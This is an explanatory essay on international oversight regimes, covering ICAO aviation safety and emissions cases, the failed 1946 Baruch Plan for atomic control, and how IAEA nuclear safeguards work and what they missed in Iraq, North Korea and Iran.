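ICAO's audits were poorly suited to catching this because they check whether a government has a sound process for approving aircraft and do not re-examine the designs. States score highest on airworthiness, at 82.5%, yet that is the subject on which the system failed here. Outside penalties did not help beforehand either, because the FAA is the one that grades other countries' regulators, and no foreign government could have refused to trust American certificates without grounding much of its own fleet.

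After the second crash, foreign regulators acted before the FAA did. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, the EU a day later, and the FAA on 13 March, three days after the crash. The EU's safety agency insisted on its own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA. The system corrected itself in that other states withdrew their trust in the FAA, but they had grounds to do so only after a second crash.

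Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of that job to Boeing. Two months later a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the Justice Department's request.

### Flight MH17 and Russia's leased aircraft

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed forces were fighting the Ukrainian government there. Ukraine had closed the airspace up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. Article 3bis of the Chicago Convention forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members added the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

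Russia denied responsibility and in 2015 vetoed a UN tribunal. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took the case to the ICAO Council, which can settle disputes under the Convention. The Council found Russia responsible on 12 May 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). This was the Council's first ruling on the substance of a dispute between states. The American Society of International Law dates the formal decision to 30 June.

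In September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, disputing the Council's jurisdiction, reading of the law, facts and procedure, AP (2025) reported. Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal in a case of this kind suspends the Council's decision until the court rules, so Russia could delay the consequences simply by appealing. If it loses and still refuses to comply, ICAO's Assembly can suspend its voting rights, but nobody can make it pay compensation. The Council's decision gives the victims' families an official finding against Russia, which may be most of what the Council can offer them.

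The second Russian case concerns ordinary safety rules. Russian airlines leased many of their Boeing and Airbus aircraft from foreign companies, which had registered them in places such as Bermuda and Ireland. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU sanctions required European lessors to end the leases. Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates because it could no longer check the aircraft. Russia kept the aircraft and put them on its own register, although the Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to have two valid registrations.

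Russia then faced nearly every available outside penalty. In April 2022 the FAA moved it to Category 2, and the EU put 21 Russian airlines on its banned list. According to Euro2day's *Μπλόκο σε 21 ρωσικές αεροπορικές εταιρίες από την Κομισιόν*, the EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, said that Russia had knowingly let its airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates, and that the ban was a technical decision, not another sanction. ICAO declared a significant safety concern. Its members voted Russia off the Council that autumn and refused to re-elect it in 2025.

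None of this made Russia return the fleet. The EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines over the war, so the ban did not take any routes from them. They could still fly within Russia, the world's largest country, and to states that did not join the sanctions. Others bore much of the cost. In June 2025 a London court ordered insurers to pay leasing companies more than $4 billion for lost aircraft, though Russian companies have also paid for some of the aircraft they kept. In June 2026 the EU list still included 22 Russian airlines, according to FlyMag.

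### Carbon emissions

ICAO also handles a free-rider problem, emissions from international flights. The Kyoto Protocol left these out of national targets and asked rich countries to limit them through ICAO. For years ICAO's members agreed on very little. In 2012 the EU tried to force action by making every airline that used its airports buy carbon permits for the whole flight. China told its airlines not to pay, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. Before the end of the year the EU had suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

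The same threat, loss of access to Europe, had worked much better for safety. One reason is that the banned airlines come mostly from poor countries with little leverage, while the opponents of the carbon charge included the world's largest aviation markets. It also helps that the safety bans enforce standards the offending states have accepted, whereas in 2012 there was no agreed standard for carbon.

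ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. Airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere, such as through forest protection, to offset the industry's growth above a baseline, but the scheme does not cap their emissions. Since 2024, the baseline has been 85% of the 2019 level. If the baseline is 85 million tonnes and all the flights in the scheme emit 100 million, the excess is 15% of the total, so every airline must buy credits for 15% of its own emissions. An airline that emits 2 million tonnes buys credits for 300,000, whether or not its own emissions have grown. Cutting its emissions by one tonne reduces the credits it must buy by only about 0.15 tonnes, so the scheme gives it little reason to fly more cleanly.

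CORSIA's design deals with one form of free riding. It covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, and it then applies to every airline on that route, so no airline can undercut its rivals there by moving to a country outside the scheme. But each country that stays out removes all its international routes from the scheme. Joining is voluntary through 2026, and China, India, Russia and Brazil stayed out.

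The scheme has also cost airlines very little so far. From 2021 to 2023 the baseline was the full 2019 level, and because the pandemic had cut traffic, no airline owed any credits. Airlines must hand in their first credits, for 2024 to 2026, by the end of January 2028. Participation becomes compulsory in January 2027 for all but the poorest countries and those with little air traffic, but ICAO has no penalty of its own for a state that fails to apply the scheme.

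## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In the 1930s governments would not hand their airliners and bombers to an international body. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, although it was the only country with atomic bombs. The UN argued over the plan for more than three years, but it never took effect. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its advantages before the other did.

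### From Hiroshima to the United Nations

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling the technology. Bohr made little impression on Roosevelt, and Churchill suspected him of passing secrets to the Russians.

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Bohr's proposal soon became respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons. Many people expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in the next major war, and the Second World War had convinced them that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already setting up new bodies such as the UN. The scientists who had built the bomb were famous, and they campaigned hard for international control.

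In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its 12 members were the 11 states then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

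### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American government now needed a plan to put to the Commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the government's electricity and dam-building agency in the Tennessee Valley. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It describes how the consultants began by looking for a workable system of inspection and unanimously decided that inspection alone could never work.

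The consultants' argument started from physics. Making atomic power and making bombs require mostly the same steps: mining uranium, refining it, and producing material whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. If states promised only not to make bombs, an inspector who found a plant producing this material would still have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, and probably students too.

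Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. They could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they did not know about, and good scientists would not want a career of checking other people's accounts. Constantly questioning a country's good faith would cause friction, and any country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a motive to start its own secret project.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the world's uranium, run the mines, refineries and plants that could contribute to a bomb, and do its own research, including on explosives. States and companies could still do safer work, such as running power reactors on fuel the Authority supplied. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers a similar arrangement for AI under the name "International Monopoly".

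International ownership would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. This was practical because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were rare. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries could fall back on the plants on theirs.

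Part of the plan depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element. The consultants hoped this would make the fuel useless for bombs unless someone removed the added isotope in a large and complex plant. Other scientists soon objected that denaturing offered much less protection than the public supposed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, effective denaturing never proved possible.

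### Baruch's changes

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He kept the report's idea of an international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

His main change was to add punishment for violators. Acheson's group had deliberately left this out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto sanctions, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic cases. He argued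 that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate.

Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no UN vote could stop them. Baruch nevertheless told the American public repeatedly that the clause was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

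### Who would give up what first?

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months and, within six, pass laws to punish violators, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. One committee would work out how to share scientific information and another how to prevent harmful uses. The Security Council veto would remain. In July, Gromyko said that the Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

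The two governments thus proposed nearly opposite sequences.

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | States reveal their uranium and thorium deposits | States ban atomic weapons and destroy them |
| Later steps | The Authority takes control of dangerous plants, and the United States then gives up its bombs | States agree on how to supervise the ban |
| If the process stopped halfway | The United States would still have its bombs and would know where Soviet uranium was | The United States would have no bombs, and a secret Soviet project could continue |

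In the pollution example in the first section, both states choose at the same time, but in 1946 one had to go first. The United States and the Soviet Union could not give up bombs one for one, because only the United States had any. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

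The American advantage was only partly Baruch's doing. Barnard and his fellow consultants had written in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that if the plan collapsed, a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date. It also estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a capable rival one year of a five-year weapons effort. The consultants intended nearly all of the American advantage to disappear once the plan was in full operation, but that would take some years. In the meantime, Moscow would have had to trust Washington to see the process through.

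### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

In October 1946 the Commission's scientists reported that they knew of no technical reason that control would be impossible. Their Soviet colleague called these conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information had come from the United States. Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly.

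Soviet diplomats made some concessions. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes the cables between Molotov and Stalin. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote.

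On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko was still asking for an early ban on atomic weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a complete control treaty. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, was therefore too hopeful in telling New York Herald Tribune readers that the veto was the only major disagreement left.

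*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks from there. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission rejected 12 amendments proposed by the Soviet Union, which voted against the Commission's second report that September. In May 1948 the Commission announced that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union then vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's reports. That autumn the General Assembly backed the majority plan in a nonbinding vote of 40 to 6.

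In November 1948 the Soviet government prepared instructions for its delegates on a proposal to give countries quotas for atomic production. The delegates were to argue that quotas were useless without a ban on weapons, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the talks that November. When states founded the IAEA in 1957, they settled for a weaker system, in which inspectors would check plants that stayed under national control.

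### Could any plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. They think better policymaking in Washington would probably not have saved the plan. Wu, who wrote before historians could use the Soviet archives, found more fault with American diplomacy. She thought the United States relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

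The archives have mostly strengthened the case that Stalin would have refused. He began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A diplomat's late recollection is weak evidence, but it fits what Stalin did. Holloway points out that Stalin and Molotov had good reason to word their cables as carefully as serious negotiators would, even if they expected no agreement. A reasonable-sounding Soviet alternative would reduce the political value of the American monopoly.

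A state can build a weapon partly to bargain with it, so the Soviet bomb programme alone does not prove that Stalin would have rejected every offer. His hostility to foreign inspectors is stronger evidence. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the United States would have located the mines and factories that American bombers would need to destroy. Any workable plan had to include such inspectors, so Stalin would have had the same objection to a fairer plan.

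American insistence on keeping the bomb until the control system was in place was also a serious obstacle, though nobody can say whether giving up this demand would have changed Stalin's mind. Baruch never even offered to stop making bombs during the talks. Some American officials saw the bomb as a replacement for the army, which had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe. Others thought it gave the United States power over its rivals. The historian Shane Maddock regards the Baruch Plan as deliberate propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure about the original motive, but they believe that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for appearances.

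Secrecy made the American nuclear monopoly look more valuable than it was. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and even Truman did not know how few. One military plan from January 1946 had assumed 196. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, which proved right. Groves controlled the secret information, so few people could challenge him.

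A better forecast of Soviet progress towards a bomb would have given Washington a stronger reason to compromise, but it might also have strengthened the case for attacking first. Several American generals favoured force to prevent a Soviet bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe list a more alarming estimate of Soviet progress among the conditions that could have made such an attack realistic. Secrecy clearly damaged the debate, but more openness would not necessarily have led to a treaty.

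Domestic politics explains Baruch's appointment and much of the quarrel over the veto, and it limited what the United States could offer. In the summer of 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The fight over that law took up much of the scientists' time, which they might otherwise have spent examining the plan for international control. But domestic politics is a weaker explanation for the plan's failure than the order of its steps. If Truman had sent Lilienthal to the UN instead of Baruch, the plan would still have let the United States keep its bombs until a late stage.

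Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were getting worse. Early in 1946, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. An offer in the autumn of 1945 would have come before these events, but Stalin had already started his atomic bomb programme. Only an approach during the war, as Niels Bohr wanted, could have preceded that decision, and Bohr had not worked out how control would operate.

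The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. But that would have removed only one obstacle, because the United States would still have had to give up the bomb.

### How far the lesson goes

The episode is good evidence that a shock can make a radical proposal respectable. A year before Hiroshima, Bohr's much vaguer idea had made him look like a security risk. By June 1946 the American government was publicly offering to place its atomic plants under international ownership, and ten governments voted for a version of the plan that December.

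But this support was shallow. In an October 1945 poll, 67% of Americans wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council. Officials such as Baruch backed international control as long as the United States had to give up little. Serious American interest ended within a year of Hiroshima, although the formal talks continued until 1949.

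The evidence that a rival will refuse a plan that preserves the other side's lead is weaker, because Stalin might also have refused a plan that removed that lead. Still, he could have objected to Baruch's terms without being especially attached to the bomb. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Baruch answered that a country needed more than words before it gave up a winning weapon, and Stalin could have made the same argument about giving up his uranium.

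## How do nuclear inspections work, and what have they missed?

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would store it and supply it to other countries for power, farming and medicine. The plan was much smaller than the one Baruch had presented in 1946, and no country would have to give up its bombs or factories. Governments spent the next three years writing a statute for the agency, which became the IAEA.

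The fuel bank never became important, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. But the exchange behind it survived, and countries still get help with nuclear technology in return for letting inspectors check that they are not using it for weapons. The IAEA still provides the help and carries out the inspections. In September 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, told its General Conference that nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026).

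An agency that promotes reactors has some reason to go easy on the countries that build them. But many developing countries joined to get help with nuclear technology, and would have had little reason to admit inspectors without it. A more serious objection is that this help, including research reactors and training, can bring a country closer to a bomb.

At first the IAEA checked only the reactors and fuel that suppliers or owners had placed under its supervision. The NPT widened its work by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

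### From declaration to referral

Safeguards start when a state declares the design of each nuclear facility to the IAEA and sends regular reports on the material inside. Under the original rules, a state could wait to submit a new plant's design until about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The current rules require a first notice as soon as the state decides to build. Inspectors then compare the building with the declared design.

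The plant's operator keeps accounts of nuclear material much as a warehouse does of its stock. From time to time the operator measures all the material on site, and inspectors check the result by counting, weighing and taking samples. Checking is fairly simple at most reactors, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count and identify.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. As long as the seals are intact and the camera footage has no gaps, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements, which they call continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they may have to measure everything again.

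Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which they send to laboratories. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, tends to leave tiny particles that show how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Even a critical paper by an American physicist, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), quotes an assessment that this sampling dramatically improved the chance of catching illicit enrichment at declared plants.

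If inspectors find a problem that the state cannot explain, Grossi reports it to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds that the state has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires it to inform all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance from the state, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. The Council's permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

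In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and visited more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). That averages about ten days per location. The IAEA's regular budget for verification was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, and some governments also made voluntary contributions.

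### How much material, and how soon?

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, and sets a goal for how soon it should detect "diversion", its term for theft of the material by the state.

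| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
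| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran, who quotes the detection goals from an earlier edition of the agency's glossary, thinks the one-month goal makes little sense, because a state that had prepared everything else could finish the nuclear parts before inspectors were due to notice that material was missing. Even if they noticed at once, he argues, diplomats would have no time to act. He also thinks the significant quantities are several times too high, and reports that tight budgets and resistance from member states made inspections less frequent than the goals implied. But the estimates assume a state that has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts, which few states could do unnoticed. The agency accepts longer detection times where it is satisfied that a country has no secret nuclear activities.

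Measurement error is a harder problem. Some plants handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, so inspectors cannot count it item by item. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, are the most difficult. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and every measurement is slightly off. Cochran puts the usual gap between the accounts and the measured stock at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through in a year. That is 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity, for a small plant that handles 800 kg a year, and 40 to 80 kg for a commercial plant ten times as large.

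Suppose a large plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships out 7,900 kg. At the end of the year the operator measures 570 kg. The amount unaccounted for is the stock the books predict minus the stock the operator finds:

(500 + 8,000 − 7,900) − 570 = 30 kg

That is nearly four significant quantities, but it may be only measurement error. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 40 kg, the low end of Cochran's range, a plant with no missing material would show a gap of 30 kg or more in about 23% of years. An alarm set at 8 kg would go off at such a plant in 42% of years, and governments would soon ignore it. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the IAEA would have to set the alarm at about 66 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then set it off only about 7% of the time.

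More careful measurement reduces the error, but the error still grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA therefore uses other checks alongside the annual accounts. At Rokkasho in Japan, the only reprocessing plant of this size in a country without nuclear weapons, the IAEA installed its own instruments during construction and planned to keep inspectors on site whenever the plant was running.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

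In the recorded failures of nuclear inspections, inspectors missed secret programmes altogether, found violations that governments then failed to stop, or had to leave after governments attacked nuclear sites. No known weapons programme has obtained its material by hiding small losses in the accounts of a large plant.

Iraq was the first major failure of detection. It had joined the NPT and let inspectors visit its main nuclear centre about twice a year, and they reported no diversion of nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in Iraq. Inspectors then found a secret uranium enrichment programme that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at the centre they had been visiting. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, which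 the war interrupted.

Before 1991, inspectors spent almost all their time checking whether declarations were correct and did little to find out whether they were complete. In theory the IAEA could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used this power to look for one and had little information of its own about where to look.

The main remedy was the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. After several years, the IAEA may reach what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use.

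The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 144 states by June 2025, while 191 had some kind of safeguards agreement. An EU statement to the Board said that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 others were still under evaluation. In countries without the protocol, the agency can generally vouch only for the material they have declared, as in Iraq before 1991.

Iraq also provides one of the best arguments for inspection. During the 1990s the IAEA dismantled what was left of the nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and the following March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American search teams later reached the same conclusion. The inspectors, who had full access and a decade of experience in the country,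 had judged Iraq's nuclear programme more accurately than the invading governments.

### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. One isotope of plutonium gradually decays into the element americium, so the inspectors could use the amount of americium in a sample to estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium. Their samples pointed to several occasions, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

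The United States then showed the Board satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years but were never able to determine how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The deal broke down in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In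 November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea was extending an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

IAEA inspectors found North Korea's first violation within months of arriving, fourteen years before its nuclear test. Governments had plenty of warning but few good options. China would not support heavy pressure, and a war would have exposed millions of South Koreans to North Korean artillery. Detection did little to stop a state that was prepared to become an outcast. American intelligence, not the IAEA, raised the alarm about the later enrichment programme.

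South Africa was a much easier case because its government wanted the world to believe it. The country had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. President F.W. de Klerk revealed this only in March 1993 and then invited the IAEA to examine the whole programme. Inspectors interviewed staff, went through years of operating records and compared the enriched uranium on hand with what the plant could have produced. They also watched South Africa make its underground test shafts unusable.

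The IAEA found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. It could not prove that every kilogram was accounted for, because records of past production contain the same kind of measurement error as the accounts of a working plant. Its conclusion rested partly on how freely the South Africans had answered questions and opened buildings to inspectors.

### Iran from 2002 to 2025

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, that inspectors had not found. Iran maintained that the old rules had not yet required it to declare the enrichment plant at Natanz. But the inspectors who followed up found that Iran had also hidden nuclear material and experiments for about 18 years.

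The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for these measures. Iran kept enriching, but the sanctions meant other governments could offer relief from them in return for limits on its nuclear work.

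Under its 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons. It also shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and applied the Additional Protocol. In exchange, the powers lifted many of their sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump pulled the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

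Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, four years before its nuclear sites were bombed, and IAEA inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the plants' output.

Inspectors were also still trying to explain man-made uranium particles that the IAEA had found during visits in 2019 and 2020 at three places Iran had never declared. Iran did not give explanations that the agency considered credible. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

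### What the strikes did to inspection

Before the strikes, the IAEA could account for nearly all of Iran's most sensitive material, uranium enriched to 60%. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have needed to enrich it further to reach weapons grade. By late 2026 the IAEA could not give the stock's size or location, but it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

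The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Britain, France and Germany also brought back UN sanctions that month, which the 2015 deal let its members do if Iran broke it. By November the agency had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But on 20 November the Board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

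On 26 February 2026, Grossi was advising American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more. Since then the IAEA has visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again from September. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out any return to the bombed sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

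Just before the first attack, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were about to visit when the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Satellite pictures have also shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored highly enriched uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

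Supporters of the strikes can point out that they destroyed or badly damaged the programme's three main enrichment plants, and Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding. He added that nothing could replace access, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The bombing reduced what Iran could produce at the known plants, but it also left outsiders unable to say what had happened to the material already produced. A small secret plant would matter far more if Iran still had 440 kg of this uranium.

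Iran argues that it can keep inspectors out because the attacks made access impossible. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, relied on rules of treaty law that excuse a state from its obligations when meeting them becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He pointed out that the IAEA itself had withdrawn for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

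The safety argument is somewhat persuasive for a site full of rubble and unexploded bombs in a country still at war. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the first strikes did not hit. The lack of a proven diversion is also not enough, because safeguards are meant to let inspectors establish that the material is still there. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

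Iranian officials also suspect that inspections would help their enemies. The deputy foreign minister said the IAEA probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he was right, Stalin had a similar reason to keep inspectors out in 1946, and Iran had just suffered two attacks on sites it had declared.

### The Board, the Council and the system's defenders

The Board took fifteen months to report its finding on Iran to the Security Council. In a joint statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said the Board had repeatedly put off this duty to give Iran time to change course. They told the Board that inspectors had done their job and that it was time for the Board to do the same. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions.

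Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the UN Security Council, where they can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). When the IAEA referred Iran under the same procedure in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, but relations among its permanent members have changed since then.

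Defenders of the system blame this on governments. They think the IAEA, which has no army and cannot impose sanctions, should be judged by whether it finds violations and reports them honestly. By that standard it failed in Iraq before 1991 and in Iran before 2002, but did well in North Korea in 1992 and Iraq in 2003. This argument is fair to the inspectors but less convincing as a defence of the whole system. The system is supposed to deter states by threatening them with early detection, but a government that expects no serious consequences has little reason to fear detection.

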